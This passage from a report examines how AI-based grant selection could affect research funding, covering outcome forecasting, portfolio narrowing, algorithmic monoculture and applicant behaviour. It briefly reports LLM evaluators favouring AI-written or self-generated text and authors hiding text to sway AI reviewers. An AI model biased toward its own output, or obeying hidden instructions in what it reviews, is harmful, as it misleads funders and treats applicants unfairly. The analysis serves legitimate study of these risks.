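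A funder also has to decide which fields' citations to count. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited by other fields, but no clear advantage in citations from their own field. A cancer agency that trained a model on citations from cancer research would miss most of the benefit of novel work. Journal prestige is no better as a target, since highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers.

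A longer horizon requires older training data, though. A funder that trains a model in 2026 to predict fifteen-year citations has complete data only for papers published by 2011. The model would reflect which subjects and methods succeeded in an earlier period of science. With a three-year target, the training data could include papers published as recently as 2023.

### Whether LLMs can forecast results

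An LLM can base a forecast on a project's description instead of waiting for early citations. The best evidence that such forecasts can work comes from machine learning, where researchers can avoid the selective labels problem by running every experiment, including those that a model predicts will fail.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three AI models propose and make 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Five models then forecast how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its forecasts shared about half of their variation with the actual results (R² = 0.49).

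Under a simple statistical model, the idea a forecaster ranks highest achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. For Opus 5.5, this fraction is 70%.

Accuracy like this could help a funder a great deal. If 100 of 1,000 proposed projects would succeed, and the forecaster is right 82% of the time for successes and failures alike, a funder following its forecasts would back 82 of the successes and 162 of the failures. About a third of the funded projects would then succeed, compared with a tenth if the funder chose at random. The funder would also reject 18 projects that would have succeeded.

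Real proposals would probably be harder to sort, because half of the changes Bansal and colleagues requested were meant to make the program worse, so the ideas varied more in quality than serious applications would. Every model also underestimated large effects. When a change improved a score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted about 1.2. Underestimating large effects does not affect the order of the projects, but it could lead a funder to reject an expensive breakthrough because the predicted benefit seemed too small for the price.

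Training on past results can make even small models useful. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that picked the better of two machine learning ideas 77.1% of the time after training on pairs with known benchmark results.

Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar in which GPT-4 also predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. LLMs tend to overestimate the size of effects in social science, whereas they tend to underestimate it in machine learning.

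Forecasts in the natural sciences have been much less accurate. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14–26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The human experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% at every level of confidence. A funder could follow the experts' forecasts when the experts were confident and pay for experiments when they were not, but it couldn't use the models' confidence to make that choice.

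Another kind of forecast concerns what scientists will study next. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date and compared up to five predicted ideas with later papers. Older Qwen2.5 models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but they also made broader predictions, which are easier to match with a later paper. The researchers could not determine how much of the Qwen models' lead came from this breadth.

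In *Use Artificial Intelligence to Analyze Government Grant Data to Reveal Science Frontiers*, Ikeda and Thakur (2025) propose that US agencies use AI to spot research trends in grant applications, since these describe research before anyone has done it. An agency could use the results to prepare for a growing field or to find gaps. But if it simply funded the topics predicted to be most popular, much of its money might go to work that scientists would have done anyway.

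### Deep Funding

Deep Funding uses AI to divide a budget among projects. It funds the open-source software behind Ethereum, a blockchain network, so it is only indirect evidence about research grants. The design follows an idea from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who describes AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. Human jurors compare a sample of projects, competing AI models assign every project a share of the money, and the models that best predict the jurors' judgements gain influence.

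For example, one juror might say that project A is four times as valuable to Ethereum as B, and another might say that B is twice as valuable as C. These answers imply a ratio of 8:2:1, so A would receive 73% of the money, B 18% and C 9%. Jurors often contradict one another, so the organisers calculate the shares that best fit all the answers, while limiting the effect of extreme ones.

The organisers describe the first trial in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. In late 2025, experts made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects, and the organisers divided the money according to the winning model from 30 entries. In the next round, worth $350,000, the same model selected 80 of 201 new candidates. People then removed the ineligible ones and added projects from the trial, bringing the total to 98.

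The winning model also set the opening prices in a prediction market. Traders, many of them using their own models, profit if they move a project's price closer to the jury's eventual judgement. The final prices determine the payments. However, Gitcoin, the funding platform behind the round, lets evaluators overrule the market if prices are volatile or the evaluators suspect manipulation.

When the organisers wrote their report, traders had bet only about $1,500. The winning model's opening prices may therefore have influenced how the $350,000 was divided more than the traders did. The organisers also acknowledge that the final shares depend too much on how much money they put into the market to keep it running.

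The jury's check on the models is limited too. The 98 projects form 4,753 possible pairs, and jurors had made about 200 comparisons, which cover at most 4% of them. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by Allan Niemerg, who built the jury's software, reports that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated the differences. Their median answer rated one project 5 times as valuable as the other, while the best fit to all the answers implied 1.8 times. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a coding tool, and Solidity ended up with about a quarter of the funding.

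In the new round, Niemerg's software shows jurors an AI recommendation beside each comparison. Niemerg instructed the AI to depart from an existing ranking of the projects less than 10% of the time. The software also shows AI-written project summaries, whose wording Niemerg adjusted to match each project's place in that ranking. Jurors found the summaries very helpful. But if the recommendations influence jurors, their judgements are no longer an independent check on AI models that produce similar rankings.

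Entrants compete to build models that predict what jurors value, which may differ from what Ethereum needs. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one entrant tested whether jurors gave more weight to projects that a lot of other software depends on. Across 98 projects, the rank correlation was −0.13, close to no relationship, so the entrant stopped relying on this measure. Jurors preferred Ethereum's main programs and specifications to the less visible code libraries that support them. Dropping the measure made sense for winning the contest, but a funder worried about neglected infrastructure might want to give those libraries more money.

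Model builders were still submitting entries in mid-2026. The organisers planned to publish the jury's judgements and settle the final payments after Gitcoin's next funding round, GG25.

Another entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* is an app that works without a jury. An AI searches the web, estimates what share of the world's economic output each scientist or programmer is worth, and divides donations accordingly. The developer described the app as a beta version and suggested testing it with about $1,000.

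### AI agents that choose their own experiments

AI research agents can propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to plan the next one. Whenever they choose which experiment gets computing time, they make a small funding decision. According to Bansal and colleagues, most agents try every idea and keep the ones that work, but some use an LLM's judgement to decide which ideas to test in full.

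Tests of these agents usually score only the final product. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) introduces a separate test of how well they decide which experiments to keep partway through. In most of these tests, people set the task and the measure of success, so the agents choose methods rather than research questions. Their early choices can still determine much of what follows, because each experiment builds on earlier ones.

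An agent that favoured its own ideas would waste computing time on them. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues compared each model's forecasts for its own ideas with the other four models' forecasts for the same ideas, and found almost no difference. However, this method can't detect a preference that all five models share. The study also included no ideas from people, so it can't show whether agents would undervalue human ideas. They might, since Bao and colleagues found that some LLM judges rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than those written by scientists.

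## How automated selection can narrow a portfolio

A funder could forecast every project's chances correctly and still choose a poor portfolio. Forecasts and review scores usually treat each proposal separately, but a project's value also depends on what else the funder supports. If nine teams are already testing one treatment, a tenth may add less than the first team to test a different one.

### Why a funder might back the weaker approach

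Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. In his example, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51% to 49% in the morning, and an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all work on phlogiston before noon and all switch to Lavoisier's theory soon afterwards. Each would be acting sensibly, but with the evidence so evenly balanced, chemistry would do better if some chemists worked on each theory.

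In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, continental drift seemed to face insurmountable problems because the forces needed to move continents looked impossibly large. Kitcher argues that geology was better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway.

A small calculation shows how much variety can be worth. Suppose a funder can support ten teams working on one disease. Approach A has a 60% chance of being viable and approach B a 40% chance, independently of each other. Each team working on a viable approach has a 30% chance of success, and an approach that isn't viable always fails. If *n* teams work on A:

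chance that at least one team succeeds with A = 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^*n*)

The chance that at least one team succeeds is 58% if all ten work on A, and 67% if six work on A and four on B. Dividing the teams helps more if exactly one of the two approaches is viable, which is closer to Kitcher's own assumption, because the chance with divided teams is then 83%.

A model that scored each proposal separately would not choose this division, even if its forecasts were perfect. Each proposal on A has an 18% chance of success (0.6 × 0.3) and each on B has 12%, so the model would rank every A proposal above every B proposal. But once nine teams are working on A, a tenth would raise the chance of at least one success only from 57.6% to 58.3%, while a first team on B would raise it to 62.7%, because B might work even if A can't.

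A funder that wants as many successful projects as possible should put all ten teams on A, which produces 1.8 successes on average, compared with 1.56 if the teams are divided. Dividing the teams is better for a funder that needs a single working treatment. Human reviewers usually score proposals one at a time too, so the problem is not specific to AI. It gets worse if a funder replaces the staff who look at the whole portfolio with a ranked list.

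Kitcher also described a case where concentrating teams on one approach is better. Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them, then improve quickly and eventually level off. If A and B each need all ten teams to reach their full promise, Kitcher's formula for this pattern gives the six–four division a 47% chance of success, compared with 60% for putting all ten on A. This could apply to research that needs a large shared instrument or a big clinical trial. Dividing the teams is better again if each approach needs fewer than half of them.

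Scientists may also divide themselves between approaches without a funder's help. If a prize goes to whoever solves the problem, joining a crowded approach means competing with more rivals. In the example with ten teams, if scientists were ambitious in the way Kitcher describes, seven teams would work on A and three on B, which is almost as good as the best division. However, the three teams on B need money, so ambition can't produce this division if their only funder ranks every B proposal below every A proposal.

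Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, made a stronger case for variety. They simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which each location is a research approach and its height is the approach's significance. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had already tried, did far better than scientists who ignored one another, while "followers", who preferred those approaches, did worst.

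Later work weakened this result. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identified errors in the original analysis and argued that deliberately seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, built a different landscape model in which a mixture of followers and explorers did help. The benefit disappeared if scientists were too inflexible in choosing new topics and knew too little about work unlike their own. Inflexibility matters for funders because Myers found that biomedical scientists need a great deal of extra money to change topics even slightly.

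These are all models, so they can show why variety might help but not how much a particular funder needs.

### How to measure variety

A funder that wants to know whether AI has narrowed its portfolio needs a measure of diversity. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) divides diversity into three parts. *Variety* is the number of topics in the portfolio, *balance* is how evenly the money is spread across them, and *disparity* is how different the topics are from one another.

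The Rao-Stirling index combines all three:

index = sum of *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ × *d*ᵢⱼ over all *i* ≠ *j*

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of the money that go to topics *i* and *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between those topics, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The sum includes each pair of topics in both orders. The result is the average distance between the topics of two dollars chosen at random from the budget.

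A funder of Alzheimer's research might have three possible topics: drugs that remove amyloid, drugs that stop the body from producing it, and the possible role of infection. Using made-up distances, suppose the two amyloid topics are 0.2 apart and each is 0.8 from the infection topic.

| Removing amyloid | Stopping its production | Infection | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
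| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.40 |

A count of topics would miss most of these differences. Splitting the money between the two amyloid topics gives the same variety and balance as splitting it between infection and removing amyloid, but a quarter of the diversity, because the two amyloid topics are so similar. Spreading the money evenly over all three topics adds variety, but the index stays at 0.40 because infection's share falls from a half to a third.

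The result depends heavily on how the funder measures the distance between proposals. If it compares their wording, two teams testing opposite explanations of the same disease may look almost identical. In *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, van Dam (2019) notes that researchers have no unified way to measure diversity and its three parts. A funder would therefore do well to report all three separately, along with the index.

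A higher index isn't always better, either, because a funder could raise it by supporting weak proposals on remote topics. The index is most useful for comparing the awards a funder makes using an AI tool with those it would have made without one, if someone also checks the quality of both sets.

### How a small preference can grow

AI could narrow a portfolio gradually if a funder trains a model on its own past decisions. Suppose approaches A and B are equally good, but A happens to receive 60% of the awards. The training data then contains more successful proposals on A, so the model may score A a little higher in the next round. The funder then makes more awards to A, and these become training data for the following round.

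A simple formula can represent this feedback. Let *x* be A's share of the awards, and let its log-odds be ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)), which is zero when A and B have equal shares. In each round:

log-odds of A's new share = *g* × log-odds of A's old share

If *g* is above 1, the model favours precedent and the larger approach grows. If *g* is below 1, the shares move closer together.

| *g* | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
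|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 59% | 56% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 60% | 61% | 66% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 60% | 62% | 73% | 92% |

The values of *g* are invented for illustration, and no funder appears to have published a measurement of its own *g*. The formula also leaves out new evidence about A or B, and new topics that might replace both.

It does show why the early stages would be hard to notice. With *g* = 1.2 and 200 awards a round, A gains about four grants in the first round, while chance alone would typically change A's total by about seven. After ten rounds, the portfolio still contains both approaches, so its variety has not changed, but its Rao-Stirling index has fallen by 71%.

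The outcome also depends on the starting shares rather than on merit, since the two approaches are equally good. If A had begun with 40% of the awards, it would have ended with 8%.

*g* could rise at "la Caixa", which plans to count proposals rejected at the AI stage as examples of low quality. Applicants could raise it further by copying what wins, and *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that proposals with more signs of LLM use were closer to recently funded work. But scientists' reluctance to change topics would slow the narrowing, because proposals on B would keep arriving for years.

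Human reviewers might also have a *g* above 1. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Like AI, human reviewers also learn what good research looks like from work that others have funded. AI would narrow the portfolio only if its preference for precedent were stronger than theirs. But a funder that uses one model for every decision applies the same preference each time, while a human panel's preference can change when its members change.

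The best-studied feedback of this kind comes from policing. Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, send officers there, and then update the software with the crimes those officers record. Ensign et al. (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove why such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the problem but could not remove it. Adjusting the input data to correct for where officers had been looking did remove it.

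A funder has a similar problem, since it mostly sees results from projects it supported. Suppose it makes 60 awards for approach A and 40 for approach B, and a tenth of each succeed. A model that learns from the number of successes would favour A, which has six to B's four. Learning from successes per award instead would make the model treat the approaches equally. This correction fails once B receives so few awards that its success rate is mostly luck, and it can't help an approach that receives none.

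Funding differs from policing because much research never happens without a grant, whereas crime occurs in a neighbourhood whether or not police go there. The people who could have shown that B works may leave the field, so a funder that discovers its mistake after ten rounds may find few proposals on B to support.

### When funders share a model

An applicant whom one funder rejects can often try another. This helps less when many decision makers rely on the same or similar models, a situation called algorithmic monoculture.

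In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared model can do harm even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two employers each hire one candidate, using either their own human evaluators or a more accurate algorithm available to both. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, both employers can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though they would make better hires overall if neither did.

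Funders that share a selection model can be more likely to miss the best proposal, even if the model is more accurate than their own reviewers. In a simple example, two funders take turns, in random order, to support one of three proposals worth 2, 1 and 0 points. If each funder's reviewers rank the best proposal first 57% of the time, both funders miss it in 11.6% of cases. If both use a shared model that ranks it first 60% of the time, they miss it in 12.7% of cases. This is because neither funder picks the best proposal when the shared model ranks it last, whereas a second group of reviewers might still choose it. The average total value of the funded proposals falls from 2.48 to 2.47 points, yet each funder would do better by using the model, whatever the other did. These figures assume that ranking errors follow the Mallows model, in which larger errors are rarer.

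The loss in this example is tiny, and theoretical work on similar markets suggests such losses may often be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss that can arise in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The effect on an unusual idea could be much larger. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied "outcome homogenization", in which the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision maker. They compare how often everyone rejects the same person with how often this would happen if the decisions were unrelated:

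homogenization = observed rate of rejection by everyone ÷ rate expected from unrelated decisions

Suppose five funders each accept 10% of proposals. If they judge independently, all five reject a given proposal 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at least one accepts it 41% of the time. If their judgements are identical, all five reject it 90% of the time, and its chance of acceptance falls to 10%. The homogenization score is the ratio of the two rejection rates, about 1.5 (90/59).

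Bommasani and colleagues tested whether AI systems that share components tend to fail the same people. Training models on the same data reliably increased the overlap in whom they failed. Results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model, which is a general model that developers adapt for particular tasks, and depended on how the researchers had adapted it. Funders that adapt the same LLM to their own past decisions might therefore get fairly different judgements, but the tests did not involve grants.

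Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that comparisons such as 41% with 10% can mislead. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. The same reasoning applies to funders that don't support a project another funder has already paid for. Suppose 200 ideas compete for 20 awards from each of five funders, and each funder moves on to its next choice when another has already supported an idea. The funders support 100 ideas whether or not they share a model, but sharing one changes which ideas receive money.

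This objection is weaker in research than in hiring, because a person usually takes one job, while a scientist can hold several grants for related work, as many NIH investigators do. The objection also doesn't apply to triage with a fixed cutoff, because a funder that drops every proposal below a certain score doesn't have to replace the ones it drops. But it does mean the 10% figure is a worst case.

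In defence of shared models, Hedden and Raghavan also argue that human evaluators make similar mistakes to one another, because they share a culture and often see the same information. They add that an organisation could combine several different models by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers that all used such an average made slightly better hires than employers with separate models, and clearly better hires than employers that shared a single ordinary model. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical, because someone has to collect all the information the separate models would have used.

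A shared model may stop exploring too soon. Suppose approach B succeeds 20% of the time, and funders give up on it after five failures in a row. There is a 33% chance that the first five projects all fail. If all the funders learn from the same results, they may then all abandon B. If five funders learn separately, the chance that all five abandon B after their own first five projects is only 0.4%.

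Hedden and Raghavan found the same pattern when they simulated people who repeatedly chose whichever of two options looked better so far. Separate groups that did not share results were more likely than one group that shared everything to learn which option was better. A single model could avoid the problem by giving extra credit to options about which little is known, or a funder could set aside an exploration share, a part of its budget that it spends without using the model's ranking. Either approach means accepting worse expected results now in return for learning more.

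Competition might also limit the damage, though less in public research funding than in hiring. An employer can profit by hiring good people whom other employers' algorithms overlook. A public funder has less to gain from backing overlooked research, because the benefits of any discovery go mostly to other people and may take decades to appear.

### How alike different LLMs are

Funders could use LLMs from different companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers anyway.

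On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If this pattern has continued, funders that switch to more accurate models could also be making their judgements more alike.

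The way developers build LLMs probably contributes to this agreement, but it doesn't explain all of it, because some wrong answers are tempting to people too. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, cites earlier research that found the initial training data to be the most important source of LLM biases. It also cites evidence that training on human feedback makes models' outputs more alike.

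Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on job applicants. Twenty firms each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any careful reader would reject. Firms also made the best hires when they used the latest LLMs, although these agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did. Greater accuracy can therefore outweigh some loss of independence.

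The evidence closest to grant review comes from reviews of conference papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only at 0.15 with human scores. The text of AI reviews of the same paper was also more alike than that of human reviews, with an average similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.81, where the maximum is 1.

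AI reviewers often raised the same points about very different papers. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of 22% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did, but this comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because the human reviews helped determine those decisions.

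A funder that replaced its human reviewers with several AI reviewers would probably lose some points that people raise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that human reviewers had made, and three together raised only 46%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were new, so adding an AI reviewer to a human panel could still widen the discussion.

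Different LLMs may also share a tendency to underrate exceptional work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three LLMs rate 300 ICLR papers. All three rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but two gave comparatively low ratings to the papers the conference chose for talks, its most selective category. The study can't show whether the LLMs or the conference judged those papers better.

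The example with five funders shows roughly how much these correlations matter. Suppose each funder accepts its top-scoring 10% of proposals, and the scores follow bell curves.

| How the funders judge | Correlation between their scores | Chance that at least one accepts an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 41% |
| Like individual UKRI reviewers | 0.24 | 35% |
| Like different AI reviewers of ICLR papers | 0.49 | 29% |
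| With identical scores | 1 | 10% |

Going from different AI reviewers to identical scores matters far more than going from individual human reviewers to different AI reviewers. The second change may not increase agreement in practice, because funders usually average several human reviews. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, the average scores of two three-person panels would correlate at about 0.49, the same as the scores of different AI reviewers. Funders that used different LLMs might therefore agree no more than funders with separate human panels do. This comparison is only approximate, because the correlations come from different kinds of document.

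An average correlation can also hide a problem with particular kinds of research. If all LLMs undervalue the same unusual idea, its chance of support could be far below 29%. Thelwall and colleagues warn that people may be more open than LLMs to proposals on an emerging problem, such as a new virus, or more concerned about protecting diversity within a field. They suggest that replacing human reviewers entirely could make research grow unevenly and respond less well to new challenges. This concern is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it.

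### When scientists use AI themselves

The largest study linking AI to narrower research is about the tools scientists use, not the tools funders use to select proposals. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, from older machine learning methods to LLMs.

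Hao and colleagues mapped papers as points in a space where similar papers are close together. They then drew equal-sized samples of papers that did and didn't use AI and measured how much of the space each sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular results without building much on each other's work.

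Scientists who used AI nevertheless published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. A tool can therefore help each person who uses it while drawing many of them to the same topics.

The 4.63% figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. Scientists who already worked on data-rich topics may also have been quicker to adopt AI. Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data strongly influenced where scientists used AI, while funding priorities had almost no relationship with where they used it. They acknowledge that their evidence can't fully establish cause and effect.

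However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited, though this depended on how scientists used it. Both findings can be true, because many papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still concern the same few subjects. Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper.

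More capable AI might have a different effect. Most of the papers studied by Hao and colleagues predate LLMs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental research, because it makes familiar subjects easier to study, while highly capable AI encourages more novel work. Early evidence on newer systems is discouraging, though. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that the ideas AI agents generated from existing papers in many fields did not substantially expand the range of research.

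Scientists' use of AI and funders' use of automated selection could reinforce each other. Papers that use AI receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, according to Hao and colleagues. A funder that selected proposals by predicted citations would therefore tend to favour research that uses AI, and with it subjects that already have plenty of data. Work on the origins of natural phenomena, where data are often scarce, could then lose out both when scientists choose topics and when funders choose proposals.

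## How applicants adapt to automated selection

A selection system can change research before it rejects anything, because scientists propose what they expect to pass. Sometimes they change only the wording, but they may also drop a risky experiment, pick a different topic or decide not to apply. The funder can easily mistake this caution for a lack of unusual ideas.

### Writing for the funder

Scientists adapted their research to funders' criteria long before AI. O'Kane, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, interviewed more than forty researchers who had won grants from New Zealand's Health Research Council, which relies on human reviewers. Several described cutting the riskiest parts of a project to improve its chances. One said the team had done the study that suited the council's criteria, which was possibly not the one they would have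 chosen. Another had turned a programme of basic research towards practical uses after "subtle and not so subtle hints". One researcher never asked the council to support the team's most exciting new projects, knowing it would refuse.

Some applicants also felt they had to collect so much preliminary data that the study was almost finished before they asked for money. This favours ideas that a laboratory can test with the staff and equipment it already has.

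The interviews show that a funder can alter a project without asking for any changes. They covered only grant winners, and they can't show how often scientists change their projects in this way.

AI could make it easier to tailor a proposal, because applicants can practise on a fixed model, while a panel's members change and their opinions are hard to predict. Applicants could run many drafts through the same model, or a similar one, and submit the highest-scoring version. Suppose that rewording a proposal typically moves its score up or down by 0.2 points. The best of ten versions would then score about 0.3 points above the average version, with no change to the science. In one of the UKRI calls that Thelwall and colleagues tested, the model's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.29, so a gain of 0.3 points would lift an average application into roughly the top seventh.

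The "la Caixa" Foundation's plan to give the public access to its screening algorithm would allow this kind of practice. It could also help applicants find real weaknesses before they submit.

### What people do when an AI judges them

Applicants may change their behaviour even if they know nothing about the model. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 people. In one, 513 participants imagined applying to a college and were told that either an AI or a person would assess them. Those told to expect the AI described their approach to tasks as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82). Freelancers applying for a real event-planning job showed a similar shift.

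The participants assumed that an AI would value analytical traits, although nobody had told them so. If scientists assume the same, they might play down hunches and open-ended exploration in their proposals, even if the funder's model doesn't mark proposals down for including them. The shifts were small, though, and mostly concerned how people described themselves.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs, with a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT would grade them, and the rest that a person would. Those who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) in less time. They also pasted in text for 20% of captions, compared with 10% in the other group, which suggests they used outside tools more.

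Almog and colleagues report that captions from the ChatGPT group were of lower quality than captions of the same length from the other group. Without adjusting for length, human graders rated the ChatGPT group's captions slightly higher, while ChatGPT rated the other group's higher. Participants' adaptation to the AI therefore did not earn them better ratings from it. Captioning photographs for a dollar is very different from planning five years of research, but the experiment suggests that an AI judge can make people more willing to delegate some of the writing.

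Applicants might be right to use AI to write their applications if the judge prefers AI-written text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, and found that LLMs tended to prefer CVs they had generated to equivalent ones by people or other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a general preference for AI-written text but no detectable bonus for a model's own writing. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that the preference for some models' writing does not depend on the candidate's quality.

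Applicants have a reason to find out which model the funder uses if models favour their own writing. But if models all favour similar writing, any popular chatbot will help, and people who write their own proposals will be at a disadvantage. Some authors have gone further and used hidden text to try to influence AI reviewers.

### AI-assisted proposals at NIH and NSF

The largest study of how AI changes proposals is *The Rise of Large Language Models*, by Yifan Qian and colleagues at Northwestern University. It appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that August. The team analysed about 5,700 confidential proposals, including unsuccessful ones, that researchers at two large US universities sent to NIH and NSF between 2021 and 2025, along with about 131,000 public awards from the same period.

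Qian and colleagues looked for traces of LLMs in the abstracts. They started with abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then expand it again. Comparing the originals with the rewritten versions showed which words the LLM used more often than people did. If α is the share of sentences that an LLM has written or modified, then for any word:

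share of sentences with the word = (1 − α) × human rate + α × LLM rate

For example, suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM sentences. If it appears in 1.4% of the sentences in a set of new abstracts, the estimate of α is 10%. The actual method uses many words at once and finds the value of α that fits them best.

LLM use rose sharply from 2023. The abstracts split into two groups, one with almost no sign of LLM use and another centred on an α of about 10–15%.

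The team then measured each abstract's semantic distinctiveness, or how much its text differs from recently funded work. They used a language model called SPECTER2 to convert each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. They calculated the average distance between each abstract's numbers and those of all abstracts the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the abstracts within each year from 0 (most like recent awards) to 100 (least like them).

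Finally, they compared each proposal and award with others by the same researcher. The table shows how the results differed between low LLM use (the 25th percentile of α) and high use (the 75th).

| Outcome with high rather than low LLM use | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | No significant difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
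| Papers from the award | No significant difference | About 5% more |
| Highly cited papers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The distinctiveness figures come from the preprint. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) gives the same NIH figures for funding and papers for the published version. At both agencies, submissions with more LLM use were less distinctive, based on evidence that included unfunded proposals.

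These are associations, and the positive ones at NIH appear only when the study compares proposals by the same researcher. Across different researchers, heavier LLM use had no clear relationship with winning a grant, possibly because people with weaker prospects rely more on AI, which would hide any benefit. But comparing proposals by the same researcher doesn't account for changes over time. A researcher might improve an idea after a rejection and also use AI to write the new version, and then the better idea could explain the award.

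The contrast between the agencies is also less certain for funding than for papers. The study had far fewer NSF proposals, and their margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as NIH's. The difference in papers is much clearer because it is based on tens of thousands of awards. According to Kellogg Insight, both differences also appeared when the team looked only at biomedical research, so they don't simply reflect the agencies' different subjects.

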